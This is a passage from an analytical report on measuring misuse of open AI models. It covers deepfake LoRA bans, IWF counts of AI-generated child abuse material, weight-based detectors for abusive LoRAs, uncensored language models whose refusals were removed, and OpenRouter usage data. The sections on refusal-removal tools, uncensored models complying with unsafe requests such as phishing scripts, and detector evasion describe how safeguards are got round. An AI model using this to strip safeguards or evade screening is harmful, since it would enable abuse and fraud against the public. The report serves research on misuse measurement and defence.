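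The second result is stronger evidence against the view that bans only move abuse elsewhere, because it measures activity at the destination. But it may not apply to models. Members of those communities mainly came to talk to each other, and a conversation loses much of its appeal when half the participants are missing, whereas a LoRA downloaded from an archive works just as well without a community.

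Finding the archive takes some effort, and most of the files Civitai deleted have not turned up in the one archive 404 Media checked. Kamachee and colleagues argue that such small obstacles deter casual offenders. The three-site study doesn't contradict them, because it counted people who post on sexual forums, who are the least likely to give up. None of these data capture people who were deterred, such as a teenager who would have tried a celebrity LoRA on Civitai out of curiosity and now doesn't.

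### Watching several places at once

Any useful account of a removal has to include the places where people could go next. Models of real people disappeared from Civitai in May 2025, while Website A saw a surge. A monitor who followed only Civitai might have reported that the ban was a great success, and one who followed only Website A might have reported that it had backfired. The record also has to start before the removal, as the search for Civitai's deleted files showed.

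Hashes make it easy to follow exact copies from hub to hub, and a hub could also use them to block re-uploads. But changing a single character in a file's metadata changes its hash. The weights would stay the same, so a monitor who had kept the original LoRAs could still recognise the copy by comparing weights. This comparison would also keep the monitor from counting ten copies of one model as ten new models.

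Many people use hosted tools and never download a model, so tracking files alone misses their activity. Hugging Face also hosts small applications, called Spaces, where visitors can run a model in their browser. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) examined widely used Spaces and set up some of its own. Of the requests it monitored, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those (about 61% of the total) sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. The investigation has no earlier figure for comparison, so it can't show whether any of these users came from Civitai, but it does show heavy demand that a count of celebrity LoRAs would miss.

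In September 2026 the Manhattan district attorney seized 12 websites with fake sexual images of about 1,200 people, according to gen-ai.news' *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites* (2026). A researcher who was already recording posts on similar forums could repeat the comparison with this seizure, which removed sites directly, and check whether fake images of the same people reappear elsewhere.

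## Child sexual abuse material, where testing is restricted by law

The researchers who studied 4chan could download the pictures and look at them. Doing the same with child sexual abuse material (CSAM) would usually be a crime, so outsiders depend on the police and on hotlines authorized to view it. The fullest public record of AI-generated CSAM is a series of reports from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that may lawfully view, assess and keep such images. The latest report is *Harm without limits* (2026).

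Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation review reports from the public and also search for material themselves. In 2025 they assessed 451,210 reports and confirmed that 311,610 contained CSAM or led to it, according to the foundation's *Annual Report 2025*. They grade each image by severity and record whether AI made it. British law treats an AI image that could pass for a photograph as a photograph. Cartoons and other non-photographic images fall under a separate law, and the counts below exclude them.

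### What rose by 26,385%

The foundation's best-known figure is a 26,385% rise in AI-generated videos, from 13 found by analysts in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025. The percentage is very unstable because the starting number is so small. One more video in 2024 would have reduced it to about 24,500%. A slightly lower figure of 26,362% also circulates, because the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026), published in January, counted 3,440 videos.

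The other counts changed far less. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* gives a combined total of 15,036 images and videos for the two years. The 2024 figures below for still images and for all items were calculated by subtraction.

| Realistic AI-generated material | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports containing it | 193 | 491 | +154% |
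| Still images | 6,994 | 4,586 | −34% |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | +26,385% |
| Images and videos together | 7,007 | 8,029 | +15% |

Still images fell by a third in the same year as the widely reported rise. Analysts have the impression that people making this material moved from stills to video, though the Internet Watch Foundation does not record this. The fall is consistent with such a move, but also with a change in where analysts looked.

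The foundation warns that its video total depends on where analysts search and what the public reports. The 3,443 videos came from at most 491 reports, an average of at least seven per report, so one large collection could noticeably change a year's total. But searching is unlikely to explain most of the increase. If as many videos had existed in 2024 as analysts found in 2025, analysts would have missed more than 99% of them in 2024 while finding nearly 7,000 stills. The technology had also improved. The first AI videos that analysts saw, in early 2024, put a child's face on existing adult pornography, and the first fully synthetic one looked like a choppy series of photographs, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos*. The rise is almost certainly real and large, but "265 times as many" is not a usable estimate of how much production grew.

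*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that analysts found 6,310 AI images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025 (the foundation's own page gives 4,586 for 2025). These figures cover only still images, and 2025 was a low year for those, so the comparison needs care. At the first-half pace, the 2026 total would still be steeply higher than 2024's, by about 80%.

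AI images made up about 1% of the illegal images that analysts recorded in 2025, and AI videos about 5% of the illegal videos. Both shares are probably underestimates. Analysts used to recognise AI images by their overly polished look, but the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* says many are now as grainy and badly lit as ordinary photographs. Sometimes analysts can tell that an image is synthetic only because they know the victim and know the scene never happened. When they don't know the child, they may well count an AI image as a photograph, and this mistake will become more common as models improve. Desmarais (2026), in the Euronews article *‘Infinite violations’*, adds that analysts cannot go past payment barriers. They also can't see what people keep offline or exchange through encrypted services.

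Another count doesn't depend on analysts' searches, because it comes from Report Remove, a service British children can use to report sexual images of themselves. The CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* says 420 reports in the first half of 2026 concerned images that the child believed someone had faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025. This suggests the abuse is growing, although some of the images were made with ordinary editing software and more children may have heard of the service.

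The measured growth in AI-generated CSAM depends heavily on how reports are collected. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) cites 67,000 reports of it to the US clearinghouse NCMEC in 2024, up from 4,700 in 2023, a fourteenfold rise. For the same year, the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) gives a 380% rise, or nearly fivefold, in reports it could act on. American platforms must report CSAM to NCMEC once they know of it, so NCMEC's total rises when platforms search more thoroughly.

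### Open models on offenders' forums

The annual counts sort material by severity and by the age and sex of the child, but not by the model that made it. The evidence on models comes from analysts' reading of forums. The Internet Watch Foundation calls open models "the tool of choice" for offenders and reports that some dark-web forums discourage or ban the use of hosted systems because members fear the provider could identify them. This is good evidence about people who care a great deal about anonymity, but weaker evidence about, for example, teenagers who use nudify websites, which also contribute to the problem.

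On one forum in December 2025, analysts found 202 models, some of which reproduced the likenesses of identified victims. Analysts have also found LoRAs trained on pictures of a woman, now in her twenties, whose childhood abuse was photographed. Adapting a model doesn't usually harm anyone by itself, but making one of these files exploits the victim again. The count of 202 covers one forum at one time, so it can't show a trend, and the foundation expects the true number of such models to be much larger than monitoring can reveal.

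### What the law allows people to test

*Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026), by Mai, Heine and two colleagues, compares the law in England and Wales with that in the United States. Each of the four also worked on one of the two screening methods described below.

In England and Wales, creating CSAM with AI is an offence, and the Crime and Policing Act 2026 adds another for creating, possessing or distributing an image generator intended for making it. The new offence doesn't cover a general-purpose model that can produce such images but isn't intended to. But a researcher who prompts that model to find out what it can do may commit the older offence if it produces one.

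Section 111 of the same Act is meant to solve this problem. It lets the government authorise organisations to test whether a model can produce CSAM or non-consensual intimate images of adults. The defence was not yet in operation when Mai and colleagues wrote in November 2026. The Internet Watch Foundation points out that even once it is, no law will require companies to test their models before release or share the results.

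American law forbids less but gives testers no more freedom. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that the Constitution protects purely synthetic images unless they are obscene or depict an actual, identifiable child. Congress responded by banning obscene ones. Obscenity depends partly on community standards and artistic merit, so a tester could hardly know in advance whether an output would be obscene. Making a CSAM generator is an offence in Texas and Tennessee but not under federal law. Mai and colleagues found no exemption for testing. Suriyakumar and colleagues take the stricter view that even an unsuccessful attempt to generate CSAM is unlawful in the United States, whatever the purpose.

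The offences in England and Texas depend on intent, which no capability test can establish. A court would need other evidence, such as how someone advertised the model or what they named the files. Mai and colleagues know of no prosecutions yet under either country's generator laws, so court records can't yet show how often people make these models. They also list as an open problem which public signals, such as downloads or declared base models, predict malicious use, if any do.

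### Screening a LoRA without making a picture

A hub that wants to keep such LoRAs out can't legally check them by generating samples. It can read their descriptions, but this is unreliable. In *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) collected the records of 63,288 image LoRAs from a large hub and found that only 21% came from software that saves a detailed account of the training. Uploaders can also falsify or remove these records.

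Suriyakumar and colleagues instead examine what a LoRA does inside the model. An image generator of this type starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a picture emerges. At each step, the model's hidden units produce numbers called activations, which partly reflect the content that the model is moving toward. In Gaussian probing, the tester attaches the LoRA to its base model, feeds in many samples of random noise without a prompt, and records the activations in chosen layers. The software never decodes the result into an image. In the simplest version, the LoRA's profile is the average

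Φ = (1/mT) Σⱼ Σₜ Hₜ(νⱼ)

where νⱼ is one of m noise samples and Hₜ is the list of activations at step t of T. A simple classifier then learns from labelled LoRAs which profiles belong to which kind of content.

The researchers first trained 1,000 LoRAs on ordinary pictures and 1,000 on adult pornography, varying the training settings so that the classifier couldn't use them as a clue. They also checked whether the classifier had merely learned to recognise particular collections of pictures. It didn't appear to have done so for two of the three base models, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Flux. For those models, it easily separated ordinary from pornographic collections but was close to guessing when telling apart two collections of the same kind.

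The more important test used LoRAs that people had made for producing CSAM. Authorised bodies kept these files, and the researchers never held them. The classifier caught all 18 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, all 34 for SDXL and all 74 for Flux. Because these samples are small, the true miss rate could still be as high as 15% for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 4% for Flux, at 95% confidence. Both limits assume that the files are independent, which they may not be if a few people made most of them.

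False alarms matter more on a hub that receives many uploads. The classifier flagged 4.2% of ordinary Flux LoRAs as illegal. If 10 of 10,000 uploads were made for CSAM, the hub might catch all 10, but it would also flag about 400 harmless files, and its staff couldn't check the doubtful cases by generating images. The researchers suspect that a few of the flagged adult LoRAs had illegal images in their training data, so some apparent false alarms may be correct.

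Africa and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, skip the noise and read the weights alone. One can write a LoRA's correction BA as a sum of simpler ones:

BA = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In each term, v is the input pattern that triggers the change, u is the direction in which it pushes the output, and σ is its strength, with the strongest term first. The method keeps only u₁ from each of a set of layers. If the correction matrix has rows (3, 0) and (4, 0), it always pushes the output along the line through (3, 4), so u₁ is (0.6, 0.8). Halving every number in the matrix halves σ₁ but leaves u₁ unchanged, so simple rescaling does not affect the method. In tests by Suriyakumar and colleagues, such rescaling badly weakened a cruder classifier that reads weights. The method also needs no graphics processor.

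Africa and colleagues trained 957 harmless LoRAs for Stable Diffusion 1.5. 300 of them depicted synthetic faces of children, youths or adults, and the rest depicted subjects such as birds, textures and plant and animal genera. They scored the classifiers by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random member of a category above a random non-member, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. For apparent age, classifiers using the weights scored 0.993 and those using Gaussian probing scored 0.967. Across all seven subject categories, Gaussian probing was slightly better, at 0.986 against 0.976, and combining the two methods beat either alone.

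When the researchers built LoRAs that hid the age of their subject in ordinary use, the score fell to 0.83. The paper compares this with a chance level of 0.33, but chance for AUROC is 0.5, so the result is less impressive than that comparison suggests. The score for the child category alone was much higher, at 0.96. The researchers also found two other moderately effective ways to evade the detector, and sensibly withheld the details.

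### What the proxies stand for

The second study used apparent age as a proxy for CSAM, and the controlled part of the first used adult pornography. CSAM combines a child with sexual content, so each proxy covers only one part of it. A detector of apparent age would presumably flag a LoRA that a father trained on holiday photographs of his daughter, while a detector of pornography would flag a large part of Civitai. A hub could require both signs before flagging a LoRA, but Africa and colleagues did not test LoRAs that combine two subjects in this way, and they say their results don't guarantee success on real cases.

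Their evidence on false alarms can also be read two ways. They applied the age detector to 627 LoRAs of unrelated subjects, such as birds and textures, and it never assigned an age group with more than 70% confidence. That is reassuring for those subjects. They also found no confident classifications among 100 LoRAs of people from outside the age set, and took this as further evidence that the detector avoids false alarms. But a detector that had learned apparent age should have confidently placed many of these people in an age group. Its failure to do so may mean that it works mainly on faces like the synthetic ones it was trained on.

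Mai and colleagues note that a proxy might mislead because a model may represent illegal content differently from the substitute, or because offenders may train their LoRAs differently from researchers. The 126 real files provide the only direct check in either study. The results support Gaussian probing, but weight reading was not tested on them. The obvious next experiment would be to run it on the same files, through the same authorised bodies.

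### Which sign came first

The foundation's analysts saw the first AI-generated still images in spring 2023, months before it published its first report that October. Offenders were also already fine-tuning models to make images of particular children, according to a 2023 report cited by Suriyakumar and colleagues.

The few AI-generated videos recorded in early 2024 were crude, but analysts took them as a sign of what was coming. In July 2024 the foundation warned that advances in AI would rapidly increase the scale, extremity and sophistication of the abuse. Several open video generators came out in 2025, including Wan in February, and offenders started using them immediately. The number of videos recorded that year rose to 3,443.

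This forecast was useful but imprecise, and came roughly half a year or more ahead. It named no model and gave no number, and the count of stills fell the following year. The foundation both made the prediction and counted the outcome, so it may have looked harder for videos because it expected more of them.

Signals from model hubs came later. The searches that identified Wan as the leading model for sexual video date from autumn 2025 and concerned adults. The uploads they found were visible earlier, but outsiders can count few illegal models on a hub that removes them promptly. If hubs began to screen every LoRA, the number they blocked each month would be a new signal, although it would miss models that people share only on closed forums.

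Testing before release could have come earlier than any of these signs. The foundation has offered to do this testing. If the government authorises it under section 111, the foundation could both test models and later count abuse images. To link its test results to those counts, its analysts would also have to start recording which model made each image, where they can tell.

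## Uncensored language models, from upload to application

Researchers have far more freedom to study uncensored language models, which have been modified to remove their refusals. They can usually download and question one legally. For *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the AI security company 10a Labs searched for labels such as "uncensored" and followed the models from Hugging Face to GitHub, where programmers publish code, including applications that run such models.

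### Two searches

The team searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and collected everything 15 prolific accounts had published. It then used GPT-5 to sort the resulting 17,727 repositories. The study covered uploads from January 2024 to early March 2026.

| GPT-5's label | Repositories |
|---|---|
| Original uncensored model | 3,471 |
| Compressed copy | 8,164 |
| Merge with another model | 547 |
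| Dataset for removing refusals | 178 |
| False hit | 5,367 |

An "original" is an existing model, usually a well-known one such as Llama or Qwen, from which the uploader has removed the refusals. Most of the compressed copies are quantized.

Other counts differ widely, partly because they use different search terms. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found 8,608 repositories up to September 2025, but the search terms included "roleplay", which also describes models for writing fiction. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports just over 6,500 for July 2026, about half of 10a Labs' count four months earlier, presumably because it covers only models with one of three labels. All these searches miss uncensored models with innocent names. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, call finding uncensored models on a large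 scale the biggest barrier to studying them. They identified about 11,000, according to 10a Labs, by starting from a small set of examples and training software on the relations between models.

For its second search, 10a Labs looked on GitHub for the names of uncensored models and for words that describe applications built on them. It found 44,705 candidates and kept 1,643 applications. Application code can show what a model's page leaves out, such as what the program uses the model for and where it gets the weights. An earlier dataset, PeaTMOSS, mentioned in *Learning From the Best* (2026), similarly linked models on hubs to the GitHub projects that used them.

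10a Labs did not check a sample of the labels by hand, so nobody knows how often the classifier was wrong. This is a small concern for labels that separate originals from copies, because the name and file format usually show which is which, but a much bigger one for labels that describe an application's purpose.

### Why copies outlast the original

A compressed (quantized) copy contains all of the model's weights, so copies under other accounts still work if Hugging Face or the uploader deletes the original. Some copies are also in the library of Ollama, a program that downloads and runs language models on home computers, and Hugging Face doesn't control that library. People who only want to run the model lose little by using a compressed copy, but those who want to modify it lose more. Sokhansanj notes that fine-tuning and merging work much worse on a quantized model.

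10a Labs found an average of 2.4 copies for every original, but the copies are very unevenly distributed. One producer's 192 originals have about 1,800 copies, an average of more than nine each, while the other originals average fewer than two. Some originals presumably have none, so a single deletion would remove them from the hub. The number of originals without a copy would be the best guide to how much a hub could remove, but 10a Labs doesn't report it.

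Three accounts made 52% of the copies: mradermacher (2,905), Triangle104 (936) and RichardErkhov (364). RichardErkhov describes itself as part of mradermacher's team. At least 1,055 accounts had published originals, and 61% of those accounts had published only one. A hub that wanted to reduce the supply could therefore do more by acting against a few copiers than by pursuing the producers. The effect might not last, because converting a model is routine and someone else could take over.

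Acting on the copiers would also remove harmless models, but it is unclear how many. 10a Labs says that uncensored models make up 80% of mradermacher's output and 6% of RichardErkhov's. It also says that RichardErkhov has more than 26,000 models. If so, the 6% figure is wrong, because the account's 364 uncensored models would be only 1.4% of 26,000. The 80% figure may also be wrong.

Sokhansanj's estimate of how often people download quantized models is almost certainly too low. Sokhansanj reports that these models made up 47.5% of the repositories but only 10.1% of downloads, which would make the copiers much less important than 10a Labs suggests. However, Sokhansanj also attributes 21.5% of all downloads to mradermacher alone, and that account's uncensored models are mostly, perhaps entirely, compressed copies. Sokhansanj's software probably treated a repository as full precision when its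 description didn't state a precision level, and repositories that contain several levels often don't state one.

Downloads are even more concentrated than copies. In Sokhansanj's data, five accounts received 60.6% of downloads and twenty received 85.8%. The abstract wrongly describes the five accounts as "the top 5%", which would be 65 accounts. 10a Labs repeats the 60% figure as a share of models instead of downloads.

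10a Labs infers from how the hub works that copies survive removals, which is sensible, but it did not test this. Its one example is Triangle104, whose account and models disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data. 10a Labs writes that the 936 copies persist elsewhere but does not report searching for them. Triangle104 was a copier, so its disappearance is not evidence of what happens when an original is removed. When the account disappeared, 11% of the copies went with it. Few users may have noticed, because Triangle104 ranked second by number of repositories in Sokhansanj's data but only 25th by downloads.

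*LibreAGI* (2026), a post on a Korean programming forum, describes a members' archive that stores mostly uncensored models in case their hosts delete them. On 1 December 2026, all 30 source repositories listed in the archive's catalogue were still on Hugging Face.

### Do the models comply?

Sokhansanj also tested whether models with such labels comply with more unsafe requests, comparing 20 modified models with five unmodified ones. In the first version of the paper, from September 2025, the modified models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests and the unmodified ones with 18.8%. The journal version, *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), gives 80.0% and 19.2%.

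At least part of the change comes from the software that graded the answers. The first version used a DeepSeek model. For the journal version, Sokhansanj labelled 300 answers by hand and compared several graders against those labels. On the simple question of whether a model had complied, the DeepSeek grader agreed with the hand labels 89.0% of the time and GPT-5 agreed 99.7% of the time. The journal version uses GPT-5, so its figures are better, although 10a Labs and others quote the 74.1%.

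The difference between modified and unmodified models is far too large to be a grading error. Sokhansanj favoured large and recent models when choosing the 20, so a typical uncensored model may not comply 80% of the time. The unmodified average also depends heavily on one model, DeepSeek's distilled version of Qwen-14B, which complied with 39% of requests. The other four averaged about 14%.

The 50 requests vary widely in how dangerous they are. One asks for a phishing script aimed at elderly people, and another for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty, which is sensitive in China but unremarkable in most other places. Partial answers count as compliance, and so would a confident but useless answer to a dangerous request, because the test measures willingness rather than skill.

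### The jump in uploads

Until late 2025, people needed some technical knowledge to remove a model's refusals. In November 2025, a free tool that automates the work came into use. 10a Labs counted about 89 new originals a month in the 22 months before that and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after.

If the figures are right, the tool accounts for about three-quarters of this increase. About 54% of the new originals, or roughly 183 a month, came from the tool. That leaves about 155 a month made in other ways, still well above the earlier 89. The tool's share could be higher, because many uploaders don't say which tool they used. Its effect could also be smaller than its share, since some of its users would otherwise have used an older method.

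The average of 89 a month is also a poor baseline, because it covers 22 months during which output was probably growing. Sokhansanj's counts rose especially fast in the second half of 2024. In November 2025, people published about 106 originals made without the tool, which is a better guess at the monthly rate just before it appeared. Compared with that figure, the total roughly tripled rather than almost quadrupled.

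The number of accounts that had ever published an original also rose, from about 640 to 1,055, so new producers were arriving about three times as fast as before. But a newcomer who publishes a model after a few minutes' work has shown much less commitment than someone who first had to learn how to make one. Some established uploaders seem to have used the tool on nearly everything. One account used it on models from 72 families in 79 days.

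An upload in early 2026 was therefore weaker evidence of demand than one in 2024. Anyone who measured misuse by counting uncensored models would have reported a sudden rise that winter, even if nobody had changed how they used them.

The timing of interest in the tool fits this interpretation. According to *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR article published by Michigan Public, the security company Alice found that the tool had become more popular on GitHub since February 2026. Uploads had already been high for about three months by then, so a fairly small group of early users may have produced much of the jump.

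Changes in which models people modify are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Chinese models were the basis of 1% of new uncensored repositories in the first quarter of 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025, mostly because of Qwen. 10a Labs thinks people modify Qwen because it is widely used. This explanation is more likely than unusually weak safeguards, given how many derivatives of every kind Qwen has. Sokhansanj interprets a decline in uncensored versions of Microsoft's Phi models as a sign that Phi's safeguards are hard to remove, but people may have become less interested in Phi.

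### Applications had already started to rise

New applications grew on a different schedule. 10a Labs counted about 30 a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025, with growth speeding up in mid-2025. The rise began months before the automated tool existed, so the tool can't have started it.

In Sokhansanj's data, growth in uploads of uncensored models appeared to be slowing by August 2025, just as 10a Labs found applications increasing faster. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different search terms, but it also suggests that uploads and applications were following different trends before the tool widened the gap.

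10a Labs attributes the growth in applications to Ollama, which lets a programmer install a model with a single command. Programmers do seem to choose models that are easy to install. Of the 1,643 applications, 43% mention Ollama in their README, the page that introduces a project, and 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. 30% of the applications use the Dolphin family of uncensored models, which Ollama includes in its library.

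It is harder to show that Ollama caused the rise, because the argument rests on timing and Ollama's "maturation" has no clear date. The README figures allow a rough check. If 43% of the roughly 164 new applications a month in late 2025 mentioned Ollama, that would be about 70 a month. Even if none mentioned it in mid-2024, those 70 would account for only about half of the increase of 134. Ollama could explain more if its share grew over the period or if many projects use it without saying so. 10a Labs could show whether its share grew by publishing separate monthly counts for applications that do and don't mention Ollama.

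AI coding assistants are a serious alternative explanation for the growth in applications. They improved quickly during 2025 and made it much easier to write and publish a small application of any kind. The number of applications would then have risen because they had become easier to make, as uploads later did. Better open models may also have attracted programmers. Deletions could exaggerate the growth, because 10a Labs could count only projects still online when it searched, and older projects had had more time to disappear.

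Comparing the growth of these applications with that of GitHub projects that use Ollama to run ordinary models would help to separate the explanations. If both grew at the same rate, there would be no sign of a special demand for uncensored models. If the uncensored applications grew faster, easier programming could not fully explain their growth.

There is also little evidence about what happened after the tool appeared. 10a Labs gives no separate rate of new applications for early 2026, and its data stop in early March, only a few months after programmers could start building with the new models. Much of the use would never appear in this count, since people can talk to a model in Ollama without writing an application. The study shows that the number of uploads is a poor guide to the number of applications, but not that use stayed the same while uploads jumped.

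Download counts would reflect use somewhat more closely, but 10a Labs doesn't report them. Sokhansanj counted 43.1 million downloads for all the uncensored models together, not much more than the 38.4 million for a single ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Even allowing for the usual doubts about download counts, uncensored language models look like a small part of what people download from the hub.

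Conversion requests may be an easier way to measure some of the demand. People can ask mradermacher to convert a particular model, and the account's request system has about 3,000 discussions. A request usually means someone wants to run the model, so the number of monthly requests might be more informative than the number of uploads, at least until software starts making requests too.

### What the applications are for

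10a Labs classed 411 of the 1,643 applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious. It classed the other 1,232 as ambiguous, meaning they could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. It had no category for harmless projects, so a document summariser that uses an uncensored model counts as ambiguous.

The malicious category covers not only tools for hacking, fraud and malware but also applications whose content "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails". Companies also use hacking tools to test their own networks for weaknesses. A classifier that reads a project's description can't determine who runs the program or against whom, and the description may exaggerate how well the program works.

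Even a modest error rate would change the result. If the classifier caught nine in ten malicious applications and wrongly flagged one in ten of the others, the true malicious share would be about 19%. If it wrongly flagged one in five of the others at the same detection rate, the true share would be 7%. Checking 200 projects by hand would have narrowed this range considerably.

General chatbots make up 37% of the applications, while cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs make up 16% each. Another 92 applications are for erotic roleplay or stories. Only nine are dedicated malware generators, although some of the 257 cybersecurity tools could also be used to generate malware.

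It is also hard to say how many people use these applications. GitHub doesn't publish user numbers, so 10a Labs reports stars, which are bookmarks any user can add with one click. The applications average about seven stars each. Counting stars instead of applications also changes which models seem important. Dolphin accounts for 499 applications, but 109 applications built on another producer's models have 4,264 stars, more than a third of the total. 10a Labs counted any project that integrates or recommends an uncensored model, or uses one by default, so some of Dolphin's 499 may only recommend it.

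The second producer's models are especially popular in Chinese-language chat applications, and the search covered those poorly. GitHub returns at most 1,000 results per query, which cut off the results for common Chinese and Japanese terms. 10a Labs also left out Gitee, a Chinese site for sharing code, and ModelScope, a Chinese model hub. Omitting ModelScope may matter less, since Sokhansanj says the Chinese government regulates access to uncensored models there.

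Some applications use an uncensored model through a hosted service instead of running their own copy. Venice.ai, a commercial service, commissioned its own version of Dolphin and sells access to it and to other uncensored models. 10a Labs found 77 GitHub projects that use either the service or the commissioned model. Such services still seemed unusual in October 2025, when Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for hosted models.

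### Why people want them

Ordinary models sometimes refuse harmless requests, and some people have legitimate work that looks harmful out of context. Michigan Public quotes the head of Alice as saying that uncensored models help with cybersecurity research and catching criminals, and a terrorism researcher as saying that police may use them to simulate attacks. A novelist may want a convincing villain, and someone using a Chinese model may want to discuss the Cultural Revolution.

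Others object to the refusals on principle. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed the automated tool, told NPR that very few companies decide what is acceptable and that this stifles thought. Criminals use the same models, as they use search engines, and Weidmann sees this as a consequence of AI being a tool.

The case against publishing such models is mostly about scale. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that offering the results to everyone is a different matter. This argument is weaker now that removing safeguards takes little skill, but a ready-made copy still saves people the trouble, especially with models too large to modify on their own computers.

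Sokhansanj suggests letting users adjust an ordinary model's limits to their own values, so that fewer of them feel they need a model with no limits. That might satisfy the novelist, but it would do less for a security researcher who needs working attack code, unless the developer could check who was asking.

Hugging Face has little more than a name and a description to go on when it decides which of these models to keep. Its content policy bans models designed to break into systems or write malicious code, but a model with its refusals removed wasn't necessarily designed for either. In early October 2026 the company took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose uploader had advertised it for cyberattacks. A month later, Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still offered another version of GLM-5.3 without refusals, and that other accounts were advertising models for attacks. Hugging Face did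 not answer questions about why it had removed only the first version.

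## What people do with open language models once they run

Companies that route requests to models can see usage that isn't visible in application code on GitHub. One of them, OpenRouter, is a marketplace where customers can use a single account to access hundreds of open and closed models run by dozens of other firms. Its logs record which model handled each request and how much text went in and out.

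### Half of it was role-play

In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), from OpenRouter and the venture capital firm a16z, analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) from about two years of this traffic. OpenRouter's software took a random sample of about 0.25% of prompts and used a Google service to assign each one a subject. It sampled only customers who had agreed to this in return for a discount. The researchers did not read any prompts.

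Sorting by subject began in May 2025. From then until November, role-play made up about 52% of the tokens that open models handled, and programming made up 15% to 20%. Translation, factual questions, education and other subjects made up the rest.

These shares may be based only on traffic that the software could categorize. Most of the analysis excluded prompts that fitted no category. OpenRouter's current task figures also exclude unclassified requests, according to the company's documentation, *Task classification market share*. If a third of open-model traffic fitted no category, role-play would be about 35% of all open-model traffic.

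In role-play, the user and the model write a story together, with the model as a companion, a villain or the host of a fantasy game. Across open and closed models, nearly 60% of role-play tokens fell into Google's category for role-playing games and 15% into its category for adult content. If open models had the same mix, explicit material would be about 8% of their traffic. The true share could well be higher, because the Google service received at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt, or roughly 250 tokens, while the average prompt had more than 6,000 tokens by late 2025. A role-play prompt usually starts by describing the character, so a story that turned explicit later could still be classified as a game.

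A fairly small group of devoted role-players could also produce a large share of the traffic, so half of the tokens doesn't mean half of the people. A language model doesn't retain earlier messages between requests, so a chat application typically resends the whole conversation each time. If a user and a model exchange 50 pairs of 100-token messages, the conversation is only 10,000 tokens long, but the requests and replies add up to 255,000. That is as many as 1,275 people would use if each asked one 100-token question and got a 100-token reply.

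The mix also varied by model. Role-play and casual conversation often made up more than two-thirds of DeepSeek's tokens, while programming made up 40% to 60% of Qwen's, so a combined figure for open-model use would not describe either model very well.

Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that people choose open models for role-play because these models have fewer content filters. Price may matter as much. Role-play uses a lot of text, its users mostly pay for it themselves, and it was among the cheapest uses per token in the study. Closed models still handled 42% of role-play traffic in late 2025, so filters can't have deterred everyone. Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model on OpenRouter that October, so few of the open models used for role-play were uncensored.

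The main problem with using the study to measure misuse is that Google's categories describe the subject of a request, not the user's intent. A phishing email would probably count as business writing, and malware as programming. People who know they are doing something illegal are also less likely to let a company sample their prompts in exchange for a discount. The study is good evidence that ordinary uses dominate, but we can't use it to determine whether misuse is one request in a hundred or one in a million.

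### A hundredfold increase in a year

The 52% figure for role-play is out of date. OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) reports that weekly traffic rose from 5.4 trillion tokens in the first week of December 2025 to 250 trillion in late November 2026. Open models' share rose from 31% to 78%, so their weekly traffic grew more than a hundredfold, from about 1.7 trillion tokens to 195 trillion. Role-play would now be less than 1% of open-model tokens if it had stayed at its late-2025 volume, and about 4% or 5% if it had grown tenfold.

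Most of the growth came from agents, programs that call a model repeatedly to complete a task. OpenRouter classifies each API key, the code that identifies a customer's application, by seven signals such as how often it uses tools and how quickly one request follows another. Keys with agent-like usage sent 19% of tokens in December 2025 and 79% in November 2026. They made only 21% of the requests in November, but those requests were long because an agent rereads its instructions, files and earlier results at every step. In October, the average request had 86,200 tokens for keys with agent-like usage and about 3,500 for keys with human-like usage.

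Closed models still took nearly three-quarters of what customers spent on OpenRouter, because most of the leading open models cost far less per token.

Open models are also on the rise outside OpenRouter, whose customers aren't typical of everyone who uses AI. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that open models handled 56% of tokens in August on a similar service from Vercel, a company that serves web developers.

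This growth would do little to help a monitor detect misuse. OpenRouter notes that its labels describe how an API key behaves, not who is using it. An agent that repairs a company's software and an agent that breaks into it would both use tools constantly, send requests seconds apart and reread a lot of code.

A paid router also leaves out many users, including people who run a model at home, use the developer's own app or rent a model directly from a hosting company, and businesses with private servers. Aubakirova and colleagues say that small models are the ones people most often run themselves, so the declining share of small models on OpenRouter doesn't show that people use them less overall. The missing users include those with the strongest reasons to avoid leaving payment details and logs.

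### Servers left open to the internet

Some people who run models themselves are visible by accident. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. If the user changes one setting, it may accept them from anyone on the internet. Security researchers can then find it by scanning large numbers of internet addresses for ones that respond like Ollama.

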